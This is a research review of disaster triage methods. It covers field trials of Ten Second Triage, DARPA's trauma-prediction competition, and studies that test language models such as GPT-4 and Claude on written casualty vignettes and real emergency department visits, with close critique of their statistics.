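The abstract gives a treatment time of 491 seconds under Ten Second Triage, but the individual run times average 294. Either way, the last casualty who needed a tourniquet or an open airway waited well under ten minutes with the new tool, compared with 23 minutes under the older one, by which time some of these people would have died.

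Park and colleagues calculated the "ten seconds" per casualty by dividing the time for the whole scene by 37 casualties, but ten people were working at once. In the five runs with a single team of ten, each casualty took about 100 seconds of one responder's time, including walking, treatment and any waiting. At that pace, a lone police officer would need about an hour for all 37, not six minutes. The older tool took nearly seven minutes of one responder's time per casualty, so the new one is still about four times faster.

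Several features of the test favoured the new tool, Ten Second Triage. Participants had 30 minutes of training on it, against 15 minutes on the older tool. The older tool also had only one run of its own, the first of the day. Some participants met the same casualties again in later runs, though the researchers moved the casualties around. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop Ten Second Triage.

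The accuracy figures do not show whether either tool finds the right people. Park and colleagues used a different answer key for each tool. They set the correct categories for the older tool from the vital signs they had invented for each casualty, and for Ten Second Triage from the injury and how the actor behaved. The rates are also percentages of all casualties, so the 6% under-triage rate for Ten Second Triage does not show what share of truly red casualties the teams missed.

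Park and colleagues concluded that healthcare and other responders performed similarly. But in the five single-service runs, ambulance crews tagged 65 of 74 casualties correctly (88%) and under-triaged nobody, while police and fire teams tagged 82 of 111 correctly (74%) and under-triaged 11. One ambulance team had already worked the scene with the older tool, which may explain part of the gap. This is still the most important comparison for a tool meant for the officers who arrive first.

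### The US military abandons the algorithm

The US military's new triage method relies on judgement instead of a fixed sequence of checks. The Committee on Tactical Combat Casualty Care added the method to its American guidelines for battlefield first aid in 2025, and *Triage in Action* explains the reasoning. On a first pass, responders class casualties who are dying now as urgent and everyone else as non-urgent. They treat the urgent casualties on the spot, mainly for limb bleeding and blocked airways. On a second pass, they sort people into urgent, priority and routine, the terms the military already uses for evacuation. Someone whose tourniquet holds may drop from urgent to priority. The routine group includes both people with minor injuries and expectant casualties.

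The committee made this change because responders seldom used the formal tools and because it found no algorithm that had proved effective in real combat. Medics and commanders can also now use the same three words, so a commander who hears "urgent" knows to send an aircraft.

These are good reasons to stop teaching tools that nobody uses, but they are not evidence that the new method sorts casualties better. The review drew on past cases, surveys and existing doctrine but did not compare outcomes under the two approaches. In September 2025 another military committee, which covers care during evacuation, was still encouraging research laboratories to test the new guidelines (CoERCCC, 2025). SALT had also won endorsements before anyone tested it.

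Judgement-based triage is awkward for testing machines because a scorer needs a fixed answer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a contest for robots that find and assess casualties. Its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) cite *Triage in Action* for their triage definitions but turn the principles back into rules. A casualty is urgent if they have suspected life-threatening bleeding that needs treatment within five minutes, or an airway problem that needs it within ten. A casualty is non-urgent if they are expected to survive at least 25 minutes without treatment. These time limits improve on START, which does not specify how long a yellow casualty can wait.

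DARPA lists visible signs for its definitions. Severe bleeding means active external bleeding, or blood on at least four regions of the body. Respiratory distress includes gasping, snoring or more than 35 breaths a minute. An unconscious woman who is breathing quietly and has no blood on her is therefore non-urgent on the first pass, although START would tag her red. The same rules give her the highest priority on the separate scale for evacuation.

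## Triage rules learned from patient data, 2005 to 2026

The protocols described so far sort casualties into categories but don't determine which of two red-tagged people should get the only ambulance. Since 2005, researchers have used trauma records to estimate each casualty's chance of survival or need for treatment, which would let responders rank people. The resulting models mostly beat the older protocols on records similar to those used to build them, but few researchers have tested them on anything else.

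### Who gets the next ambulance

In *Precise Formulation and Evidence-based Application of Resource-constrained Triage*, Sacco, Navin and colleagues (2005) looked for the order for evacuating casualties that gives the largest expected number of survivors. Their Sacco Triage Method first scores each casualty from 0 to 12, with lower scores meaning worse injuries. A responder gives up to four points each for breathing rate, pulse rate and best movement in response to a command or to pain. *SIMEDIS*, a computer simulation of disaster response, uses the same score for its virtual victims.

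Suppose a man breathes eight times a minute (1 point), has a pulse of 130 (3 points) and does not move when pinched (0 points). A woman breathes 32 times a minute (3 points), also has a pulse of 130 (3 points), and pulls away from a pinch but cannot follow commands (2 points). START tags both red, although he scores 4 and she scores 8.

Sacco and colleagues estimated the chance of survival at each score from the records of about 76,000 Pennsylvania patients with blunt injuries. They also needed to know how quickly an untreated person gets worse. Hospital records cannot show this, because hospitals treat their patients, so a panel of experts estimated the rates. An optimiser then chooses how many people with each score should leave in each period, so as to maximise

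expected survivors = Σ S(*r*, *t*) × n(*r*, *t*)

where S(*r*, *t*) is the chance of survival for someone who starts with score *r* and leaves in period *t*, and n(*r*, *t*) is the number of such people. The number who leave in any period cannot exceed the ambulance places available.

The following chances of survival are invented to show how the best order can change.

| | Leaves now | Leaves after 30 minutes | Leaves after 60 minutes |
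|---|---|---|---|
| Man (score 4) | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| Woman (score 8) | 85% | 80% | 50% |

One ambulance carries one person at a time. If it returns after 30 minutes, taking the man first gives 0.36 + 0.80 = 1.16 expected survivors, and taking the woman first gives 0.85 + 0.20 = 1.05. If the hospital is farther away and the ambulance returns after 60 minutes, taking the man first gives 0.86 and taking the woman first gives 0.95. The best order reverses, though the casualties' conditions are the same in both cases, because the woman can wait half an hour fairly safely but not an hour.

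SALT also takes resources into account, but it relies on a responder's judgement of who is likely to survive. The Sacco method makes that judgement explicit, so others can check it. But someone has to collect the scores from the whole scene, know how many ambulances are coming, and run the software.

The field evidence is thin. Wisnesky and colleagues summarise a test in which ambulance crews assessed 20 actors and 79 mannequins. Crews were right 91.7% of the time with the Sacco score and 71.0% with START, but they still preferred START, which they wrongly believed to be faster and more accurate. Navin, who ran the test, had helped develop the Sacco method. The test shows only that crews can calculate the score correctly. Whether the optimised order saves lives depends on the experts' estimates of deterioration, which are hard to check. The method also conflicts with the Model Uniform Core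 Criteria, which prohibit counting vital signs in the first assessment.

*Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* ranks patients more simply, by their expected survival time without treatment, estimated from vital signs and injury severity. The rule ignores ambulance travel time, so if the man in the example would die before the woman, it puts him first even when the round trip takes an hour and this is the worse choice.

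### Models trained on trauma registries

In *A data-driven artificial intelligence model for remote triage in the prehospital environment* (2018), Kim, You and colleagues aimed to triage casualties from a distance using wearable sensors. They trained several kinds of model on more than 400,000 records from the American National Trauma Data Bank, using vital signs that a sensor could transmit and a simplified measure of consciousness. The best was a neural network, which learns its own combinations of the inputs. Given one patient who survived and one who died, it rated the survivor as more likely to live about nine times out of ten.

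That is a good result for predicting death, but death is a poor standard for triage because people saved by treatment count as survivors. A model trained on survival can therefore learn to give low priority to the kind of patient surgery saves. Someone also has to reach each casualty to attach the sensor.

Some systems produce survival figures without using patient data. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* describes a model trained on 7,200 generated cases spread evenly across the possible values of four vital signs. The researchers assigned a survival chance of 0% to the blue category, 1% to 50% to red, 51% to 99% to yellow and 100% to green. A figure of 40% therefore places a soldier in the red range, and does not mean that 40 of 100 such soldiers would live. An optimiser like Sacco's would give misleading answers if it used these figures.

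Xu, Malik and colleagues (2024), in *Triage in major incidents*, predicted which patients needed urgent treatment, rather than which would die. They used data on adults from the same UK registry that Malik and colleagues had used to compare ten protocols, training the models on the earlier 70% of patients and testing them on the later 30%. The inputs included vital signs, age, the cause of injury and the part of the body injured. They compared four kinds of model and chose a decision tree as the primary tool. Like a protocol, it is a short series of questions.

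The tree uses whether the casualty can breathe unaided, whether they have a chest injury, and their mental status. It identified 73% of the truly red patients, against 68% for the BCD Triage Sieve, the best existing protocol on these records. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a truly urgent patient above a non-urgent one, was 0.78, against 0.69 for the Sieve. A responder could memorise the three questions and use the tree without a computer.

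Part of this gain may come from how the registry defines urgency. Most of its truly red patients qualified through an airway procedure, which nearly every patient who cannot breathe unaided will get. If Xu and colleagues also kept Malik and colleagues' assumption that anyone with a breathing tube at the scene could not breathe, the answer to the tree's first question sometimes comes from the treatment that the tree is supposed to predict.

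Xu and colleagues' secondary tool adds a fourth input, the cause of injury. It identified 78% of truly red patients in the UK registry, with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers then validated it externally, meaning they tested the finished tool on data from a place, time or population not used to build it. On the records of 5,956 British military casualties, it identified 98% of truly red patients, but the AUC fell to 0.78.

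The 98% sensitivity overstates how well the tool worked. For a curve of the usual shape, an AUC of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 98% imply a specificity of at most about 58%, so the tool gave red tags to at least about 42% of the soldiers who did not need urgent treatment. The likely reason is that gunshots and explosions are rare and serious in the civilian registry but common in the military one, so a tool that treats a gunshot as a warning sign will flag most war casualties. As with the protocols, whether this is acceptable depends on how many treatment places are free. The primary tool, meant for first responders, had no such external test, and Xu and colleagues wanted one before anyone used the tool in practice.

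### DARPA's Data competition in 2024 and 2025

These registry studies used one set of early vital signs per patient, so they could not test whether a model detects when a patient is getting worse. A DARPA video on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes detecting this decline as the hard part of the problem, because a serious internal injury may not show until it is too late.

From 2024 to 2026, DARPA ran a Data competition alongside its contest for robots. Teams wrote software to predict which life-saving interventions (LSIs) a trauma patient would receive. DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care* reports that the first two events used more than 6,000 cases. The cases came from two academic hospital systems and included continuous heart tracings, oxygen readings and blood pressure as well as ordinary records. Twelve teams entered the first event in 2024 and scored between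 35 and 625 points, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. DARPA then changed the scoring, so these scores are not comparable with later ones.

DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2025) set out the second event. The test contained 1,273 cases that the teams had not seen, cut into 13,596 consecutive segments. After each segment, the software gave a number between 0 and 1 for each of six groups of LSI:

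- airway procedures and mechanical breathing support
- tourniquets and pelvic binders
- blood products
- chest decompression
- emergency surgery or similar procedures to control damage in the chest or abdomen
- brain surgery and related drugs

Predictions counted only if they were made no later than an hour after the patient reached hospital and at least five minutes before the treatment. They covered treatment up to four hours after arrival. If doctors put in a chest tube at minute 40, a warning at minute 34 counted, but one at minute 37 did not. The five-minute rule excludes warnings that come too late to help. It also makes it harder for software to score well by detecting preparations for a treatment that staff have already chosen.

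DARPA left the hospital data mostly uncleaned. According to *Tackling Complex Data*, DARPA also added noise and implausible values, and simulated the severe degradation or total loss of a sensor.

Each team's software ran three times with different inputs. The first run included full health records, with laboratory results, procedures and drugs. The second included basic records, such as age, injury and coma score. DARPA labels the third run "vitals only". The table shows DARPA's scores as a percentage of the maximum for each run.

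| Team | Full records | Basic records | "Vitals only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAI | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Coordinated Robotics | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| AI-TEMPO | 73% | 74% | 72% |
| CRITIC | 68% | 64% | 67% |
| LENS | 56% | 59% | 66% |
| AID3D | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Deep Breathe | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CAMA | 51% | 50% | 48% |
| AUSTERE | 28% | 46% | 29% |

MSAI lost one point when its software had no health records, and LENS gained ten. This is encouraging for use at a disaster, where nobody has laboratory results. But the third run also included the LSIs patients had already received. A patient who has just had a chest tube is more likely than most to need blood, so the software could have relied on the medic's decision rather than the vital signs. The run therefore does not show what sensors could achieve before a medic arrives.

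The percentages are also hard to interpret without the scoring formula. An answer of 0.8 scores 0.8² = 0.64 if the patient goes on to receive the LSI and 0.2² = 0.04 if not. DARPA weighted the answers so that "yes" and "no" cases counted equally for each LSI group and hospital. Software that always answered 0, or always answered 1, would therefore score exactly 50%. AID3D and Deep Breathe scored exactly 50% in all three runs, so their software may have given one of these answers every time.

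DARPA told teams that it would interpret the answers as probabilities, but the formula penalises them for reporting their true estimates. Ignoring the weights, if a patient has a 70% chance of needing a breathing tube, software that answers 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.37 on average, while software that answers 1 scores 0.70. Teams therefore always do best by rounding to 0 or 1. A team that answered 0.5 throughout would score 25%, so a score below 50% may reflect hedging as well as wrong predictions.

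If a team rounds every answer, its score equals the average of sensitivity and specificity across the LSI groups and hospitals. On that basis, MSAI's 78% would look better than the 73% that Malik and colleagues' figures give START for younger adults. But START only has to identify whether someone needs urgent treatment, using one set of signs, while MSAI's software had to predict which treatment they would receive, using up to an hour of hospital monitoring. Nobody tested START or medics on DARPA's cases.

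To win a prize, a self-funded team had to beat a baseline algorithm from DARPA's verification team in at least one run. It also had to average more than 65% across sensitivity and specificity for airway procedures and for bleeding control. For the second requirement, DARPA set the cut-off at the value that gave the best result on the test cases. This makes the software look better than it would in a hospital, which has to choose its cut-off beforehand. Even so, only one of the five self-funded teams qualified. DARPA (2025) announced that MSAI, a DARPA-funded team, came first and that Coordinated Robotics won $300,000. The published table omits the baseline's score, so readers cannot tell how much the best teams improved on it.

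### The 2026 finals

DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) replaced the single task with three, worth 40%, 40% and 20% of the final score.

In First Look, the software predicts which lifesaving interventions a patient will receive, and when, from the start of prehospital care until four hours after arrival. In one run, it receives only a short casualty report and a record of earlier treatment. In another, it also receives the first five minutes of vital signs and treatment. Comparing the two will be a fairer test of what early monitoring adds to a medic's observations than anything in the 2025 event.

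In Continuous Alert, the software receives hospital data in 30-second segments and predicts which lifesaving interventions a patient will receive in the next 15 minutes, or in the next hour for blood products. DARPA dropped the rule requiring five minutes of lead time, so the prediction window opens as soon as the segment ends. The software's input also includes treatments as staff give them. If staff sedate a patient before inserting a breathing tube and the record includes the sedative, the software can predict the tube from the drug after the doctor has already decided to insert it.

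Resource Allocation is the task closest to Sacco's problem. DARPA builds each simulated shooting or building collapse from the records of 50 to 250 real patients, and the software decides how to divide a limited supply of beds, operations, blood, ventilators and evacuation places among them. In the poorest setting there are 8 to 15 beds, no surgery and at most five evacuation places. A patient counts as saved only if they receive everything they needed, judged by their treatment in the original hospital. If the supplies could have saved at most 20 people and the software saves 15, it scores 75%.

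This scoring penalizes over-triage by an amount that depends on capacity, as Hupert and colleagues argued it should. It also creates a version of the expectant category, because DARPA treats patients who died in hospital as impossible to save, so giving them resources adds nothing to the score.

Two of DARPA's stated assumptions are strong. The first is that the treatment patients received was the treatment they needed, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section. The second is that no one who died in a normal hospital could have survived a disaster. That is plausible for most of them, but some may have died because staff recognised their bleeding too late, and software that spotted it would get no credit. The task also does not model time. Patients do not deteriorate while waiting and ambulances do not return for a second trip, so it cannot test the choice between the man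 and the woman in the earlier example.

The requirement for a prize is weaker than in 2025. A team needs to exceed only 75% of the baseline's score, so software that scores below DARPA's baseline could win if the other entries scored even lower.

Teams had until 10 October 2026 to submit their software, and DARPA planned to announce the results in November. On 22 November its results page still listed scores for only the first two events. RoboScout's $1.5 million win, covered in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026), was in the separate robot competition.

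### Patients and conditions the tests leave out

DARPA drew its test cases from the same two hospital systems as its training cases. Using separate cases guards against software that has memorised patients, but it is not external validation. Hospitals differ in how readily they insert a breathing tube or give blood, and software can learn one hospital's habits and apply them wrongly elsewhere. DARPA could test for this with its existing data by having teams train their software on one hospital system's cases and scoring it on the other's.

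Some parts of the 2025 score also depend on very few patients. DARPA's published weights imply that about 30 segments from the Pittsburgh hospitals preceded brain surgery or a related drug. Patients had about 11 segments each on average, so these might represent fewer than ten people. Because DARPA gave every LSI group equal weight, those 30 or so segments counted as much towards a team's score as the hundreds that preceded an airway procedure.

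None of the scores measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to need treatment. The 2025 formula rewarded rounding. The scores for the first two tasks in 2026, like AUC, depend only on how the software ranks its predictions, so halving every probability would not change them. But an optimiser needs the probabilities themselves. In the ambulance example with the 60-minute trip, suppose a model puts the man's chance of survival if he leaves now at 50% instead of the true 36%. It still ranks the woman above him, so its AUC is unchanged. But taking the man first now appears to give 1.00 expected survivors, against 0.95 for taking the woman first, so the optimiser sends the wrong person.

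DARPA's contest usefully included failed sensors, whereas registry studies usually exclude patients with incomplete records. But DARPA did not publish separate scores for degraded and intact data, so nobody outside the contest can tell how much accuracy a team loses when the oxygen reading is missing. The pattern of missing data may also differ at a disaster. A missing blood pressure in a hospital often means that staff were not worried, but at a scene with four medics it may mean only that nobody has reached the casualty.

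Children need separate testing for the same reason that they have their own protocol, JumpSTART. Xu and colleagues studied only people aged 16 and over, and DARPA did not publish results by age. Lerner's criteria include a procedure for burns, but none of DARPA's six LSI groups in 2025 covers it. The disasters simulated in 2026 involve shootings and collapsed buildings, with no fires or explosions. Blast injuries are also very rare in the UK registry, so the civilian data can't show whether a learned rule works after a bombing.

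The share of a model's warnings that are right also depends on the mix of casualties. In the 2025 test data, about one segment in 90 came before a tourniquet or pelvic binder. Software with a sensitivity and specificity of 78% for that group would give about 96% false warnings. Severe limb bleeding is much more common after a bombing, so a larger share of the warnings would be right, but the injuries would be ones that were rare in the software's training data.

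## Language models tested on written casualties, 2023 to 2026

The software in DARPA's Data competition needs tables of vital signs, whereas a language model can assign a triage colour from a sentence such as "man, about 40, leg trapped, talking, looks grey". Since 2023 researchers have tested this ability mostly on vignettes, and the best score on one set is 92%. But many of these vignettes state every sign that START requires, and a short program can assign the tag from those signs without error. A language model would be more useful for interpreting incomplete and disordered accounts, and the studies that come closest to testing this found much weaker performance.

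### ChatGPT before and after a lesson

On 31 March 2023, Gan, Uddin and colleagues gave the free version of ChatGPT 15 vignettes that emergency doctors had written for an earlier study of medical students (*ChatGPT's performance before and after teaching in mass casualty incident triage*, 2023). It tagged four correctly (26.7%), over-triaged ten and under-triaged one. The researchers then typed out the steps of START and asked the same questions again, and ChatGPT tagged 12 correctly (80%) and over-triaged three. The medical students had averaged 64.3%.

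Fifteen cases are too few to show that ChatGPT beat the students. With 12 of 15 right, the true accuracy could lie between about 52% and 96%. The second round also took place in the same chat, which still contained ChatGPT's first answers.

The lesson seems to have taught ChatGPT the rules without making it read more accurately. Before the lesson, it described rates of 24 and 26 breaths a minute as elevated, although START's limit is 30. Afterwards, it wrote that a rate of 26 was above 30. Gan and colleagues also scored its handling of walking, breathing, circulation and mental status, and none of the four scores improved.

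### One casualty, ninety answers

Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, ran a far larger test of GPT-4 in September 2023. They used 391 vignettes of adults and children, nearly all from a training database. Two specialists in disaster medicine tagged each one using START and agreed on 345, and a third settled the other 46. Five physicians wrote nine different prompts. A script sent every vignette with every prompt ten times, producing 35,190 triages.

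The method comes from factory quality control, where engineers check a gauge by having several workers measure the same parts several times. Repeatability is how closely one worker's measurements of the same part agree, and reproducibility is how closely different workers' measurements of it agree. In this study, GPT-4 was the gauge, the casualties were the parts and the prompts were the workers. Neither measure requires knowing the correct answer.

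Franc and colleagues coded red as 1, yellow as 2, green as 3 and black as 4, then took the range of GPT-4's ten answers to each pair of prompt and vignette. Seven yellows and three reds, for example, give a range of 1. GPT-4 gave the same tag all ten times for 1,735 of the 3,519 pairs (49%). For 99 pairs, the ten answers included both red and black. Only 27 of the 391 casualties got the same tag in all 90 answers.

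Repeating the same prompt accounted for 14% of the total variation, changing the prompt for about 4%, and differences between casualties for most of the rest. Franc and colleagues cite guidance that a gauge is adequate for general use if repetition and prompt changes together make up less than 10%, adequate for low-risk use between 10% and 30%, and inadequate above that. Engineers usually apply these limits to standard deviations, but the percentages reported here are shares of the variance. The combined 18% of the variance is equivalent to about 42% on the standard deviation scale (the square root of 0.18 is about 0.42), which makes GPT-4 inadequate, although 18% would fall in the middle band if the limits were applied to variance.

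With the prompt that produced the most consistent answers, GPT-4 was right only 54% of the time, the second-lowest accuracy of the nine prompts. Across all nine, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with a pooled 73% for people using START.

| True category | Casualties | Correct | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 35 | 80.9% | – | 19.1% |
| Yellow | 130 | 50.8% | 45.0% | 4.2% |
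| Green | 201 | 69.4% | 30.6% | 0.04% |
| Black | 25 | 64.6% | 35.4% | – |
| All | 391 | 63.9% | 32.9% | 3.1% |

GPT-4's overall under-triage rate of 3.1% is within the traditional 5% limit, but the model missed 19.1% of the red casualties. Only 35 of the 391 casualties were red, so missing all of them would have raised the overall rate to about 10%. Two newer models also under-triaged high-risk cases more often than cases overall. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of the high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22%, respectively.

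GPT-4 missed red casualties at about the same rate as people using START (20%), so its lower accuracy came from over-triage. It tagged 45% of the yellow casualties red. On average, each pass through the vignettes therefore produced about 28 correct red tags and at least 58 wrong ones, so at least two-thirds were wrong.

The study's size also makes its results look more precise than they are. Asking GPT-4 about the same 35 red casualties 90 times each shows how it treats those 35 but adds no new ones. If it missed seven of the 35, its miss rate for red casualties in general could be anywhere from about 8% to 37%.

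Every request also ended with an instruction to answer with only the colour. That stopped GPT-4 from writing out START's steps before choosing, which may have lowered its score.

### Training questions and generated casualties

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) uses 87 patient descriptions and their answers from training materials for START and JumpSTART. It presents the set as a test of ethics, because triage favours the greater good over individual needs. The prompt described a bomb explosion at a football stadium, and six models sorted each patient. All but the smallest, Mistral 7B, consistently did better than random guessing.

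Kirch and colleagues also told the models to follow moral duties, to maximise happiness, or to act as an assistant devoted to cutting costs or making profits. The ethical instructions either made no difference or lowered accuracy, and the cost-cutting and profit-making roles often lowered it too. A reliable triage tool should give the same tag with or without these instructions, because they contain no information about the casualty.

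The commercial models mostly gave patients too high a priority, while the two open models mostly gave them too low a one. Comparisons with other studies need caution because studies rank the black tag differently. Kirch and colleagues ranked black above green because dying patients receive palliative care, while Franc and colleagues ranked it below green. Tagging a walking casualty black therefore counts as over-triage in the first study and under-triage in the second.

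Eighty-seven cases is a small test set, so Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025), in *Syn-STARTS*, used Llama 3.1 to generate more. For each invented casualty, the model wrote a tag, a list of signs and a short description. Code then checked that the tag followed from the signs under START, and other automatic checks rejected implausible signs and descriptions that did not match the signs. This produced 2,000 cases, 500 for each tag colour. Hagiwara and colleagues tested six models on these cases and on the 54 adult cases from TRIAGE.

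| Model | 54 training cases | Generated cases, same mix of colours | Generated cases, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% | 20% |

The mix of triage colours changed some scores. Making the four colours equally common raised the number of casualties in the black category from 3 in 54 to 14 in 56, and lowered GPT-3.5's score by seven points and GPT-4's by four. If GPT-4 kept the accuracy that Franc and colleagues found for each colour, its overall score would be 64% on their vignettes, 66% with equal numbers of each colour and 70% with the mix in the TRIAGE adult cases.

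Small tests, such as the 15 cases Gan and colleagues used, also give unstable scores. When Hagiwara and colleagues drew sets of 12 generated cases, the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's accuracy across sets was 13 points. With 200 cases per set, it fell to about 2 points.

Hagiwara and colleagues argue that generated cases are a faithful substitute for expert-written ones. Three doctors could not tell the two kinds apart, and the models' scores on them had a correlation of 0.92. But without Mistral 7B, which did badly on both, the correlation among the other five models falls to about 0.55. Claude Opus 4 scored 26 points higher on the generated cases than on the expert-written ones, and GPT-4, the best model on the expert-written cases, scored well below it on the generated ones. The generated cases are also more uniform, with about 187 different words in a set of 54, compared with 310 in the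 TRIAGE set.

### START as a short program

The gap between 66% and 92% probably reflects how much the descriptions leave out. A typical generated case describes a 70-year-old man with a crushed leg who cannot walk, can obey commands, breathes 22 times a minute and has a capillary refill time of one second. With those values, START takes a few lines:

```
if can_walk:                              green
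elif not breathing:
    if breathing_after_airway_opened:     red
    else:                                 black
elif breaths_per_minute > 30:             red
elif refill_seconds > 2 or no_wrist_pulse: red
elif cannot_obey_commands:                red
else:                                     yellow
```

Hagiwara and colleagues used a program of this kind to check their tags, so the program would score 100% on the listed signs. A language model that scores 92% on the matching descriptions does worse than a program that could run offline on a cheap phone. The START rules that Hagiwara and colleagues gave to Llama don't specify how to treat exactly 30 breaths a minute, and neither does the Los Angeles training text. Anyone can read in a program's code how it treats that case. The only way to find out how a language model treats it is to ask, and GPT-4 often gave different answers to the same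 question.

The expert-written cases are less tidy, but they are also an imperfect test of reading. In one, a drunk 21-year-old shouts that his visibly deformed arm hurts. The answer is green, although the description omits whether he can walk. In another, a 42-year-old man has stopped breathing without the ambulance crew noticing, and the answer is black. Under START, a responder would first open his airway and tag him red if he started breathing again.

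The prompts in the TRIAGE benchmark define the four categories but do not name START or list its steps. One patient is a 13-year-old girl with an object lodged in her buttock, who has good circulation and a clear mind but cannot walk. GPT-3.5 tagged her green. The correct answer is yellow because she cannot walk, but the definitions in the prompts do not mention walking. A wrong answer here could mean that a model cannot interpret the description, did not identify which protocol to follow, or gave a reasonable answer that differs from the protocol's. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2025), the journal version of the study, names the static, simplified scenarios as its greatest limitation and does not recommend using the models for real triage.

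The newest model in any of these START tests is Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Later models would probably score higher on tidy vignettes, but even a perfect score would only match the program's.

A language model could help before the program runs by turning speech or notes into the values the program needs. Suppose a police officer radios: "Bloke by the pillar, he's breathing fast, won't look at me, hang on, he's squeezing my hand now." Someone has to work out that the man can obey a command, and that nobody has counted his breathing or tried to make him walk. A good system would ask for the missing facts. Most of the vignettes cannot test this, because their writers have already picked out the relevant signs. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) makes the same objection to medical benchmarks in general.

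Surgeons and trainees at the University at Buffalo are studying whether language models can help hospitals make better use of hurried calls from ambulance crews, according to Goldbaum (2026). In *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) used language models to standardise inconsistent hospital entries, such as those for level of consciousness and breathing equipment, but not to tag patients. They then built ordinary prediction models on the cleaned data, including a version that imitates the limited information available at a disaster.

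### The same patients as records and as conversations

The best evidence on how models triage when information arrives piecemeal comes from emergency departments. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 425 patients. The models received each case both as a completed record and as a simulated conversation between nurse and patient, built from that record and given in growing portions. They assigned a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the scale many hospitals use.

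Srirag and colleagues measured agreement with the recorded triage level by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and counts large errors more heavily than small ones. The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on completed records. All six scored lower on the conversations, even when they had the whole conversation.

In another test on 50 of the conversations, the models could choose when to commit to an answer. The best model scored 0.295. Three emergency clinicians who judged the same 50 conversations scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the conversations contained the necessary information. The clinicians tended to wait longer before deciding.

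To find the cause, Srirag and colleagues deleted parts of the conversations. Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient gives the main complaint, lowered agreement, while removing later exchanges made almost no difference. When asked for warning signs from the later exchanges, the models found them, and found more in the most urgent patients, but they did not use this evidence to change their answers. Turning on reasoning modes did not solve the problem. Neither did taking a majority vote, because the models agreed with each other more than with the correct answers.

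At a disaster, this would be dangerous for a woman who first reports a broken wrist and says five minutes later that she feels faint. But if a model can extract the signs and only fails to combine them, it could fill in the values while a program applies START, though none of the START studies tried this. The hospital result may also exaggerate the problem for disasters, because ESI requires predicting how much care a patient will need, while START uses only a few signs.

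The answer format can change how well a model appears to triage. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same description of an asthma attack that needed emergency care. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to pick one of four letters, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 attempts with the letters and in all 25 in its own words, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Franc and colleagues had restricted GPT-4 to a single word, so their 63.9% describes GPT-4 under that restriction.

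### Models on real emergency patients

The largest comparison with real patients used 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, turned each visit into a short English description with age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. Seven models each assigned an ESI level, which the researchers compared with the level a physician had chosen at the time.

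Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 in its fast mode to 0.47 for DeepSeek v3.1, and the models generally over-triaged. Nedos and colleagues excluded answers in an unusable format. DeepSeek also had the most visits excluded for this reason, 3,794 or 9.6%. At a disaster, an unusable answer leaves a casualty without a tag, so a fair score would count it as an error.

The models also chose a clinic for each patient, the task most directly relevant to triage. Nedos and colleagues scored these choices with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a clinic's patients the model identified with the share of its assignments to that clinic that were correct. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at this task, was much better at recognising which part of the body was affected than at recognising who was in danger. It scored 0.87 for eye patients but only 0.19 for the shock room, which takes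 the most critical patients.

The reference standard for these figures is one physician's decision, which another physician might have made differently, so even a perfect tool might not reach a kappa of 1. The models also worked from written notes, while the physician could see the patient. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a score of 80% or 90% on vignettes will hold for patients. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* that most evaluations still rely on simulated or curated cases.

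By contrast, in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT-4o triaged 1,505 real children more accurately than nurses did. It was off by a quarter of an ESI level on average, against half a level for the nurses, who under-triaged 34.5% of the children. This is good evidence that a language model can sometimes triage better than the staff who do the job now, but none of the children belonged in the most urgent level, so the study cannot show whether the model would recognise a dying child.

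Models have also struggled to identify patients who need immediate care in hospital triage. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models on emergency department cases, 16.8% of which belonged in level 1, the most urgent. Gemini 3 Flash assigned only 1.6% of patients to level 1 and put 78% of the true level 1 patients in level 2. A similar error, tagging red patients yellow, would be more dangerous at a crowded scene than in a hospital with spare staff.

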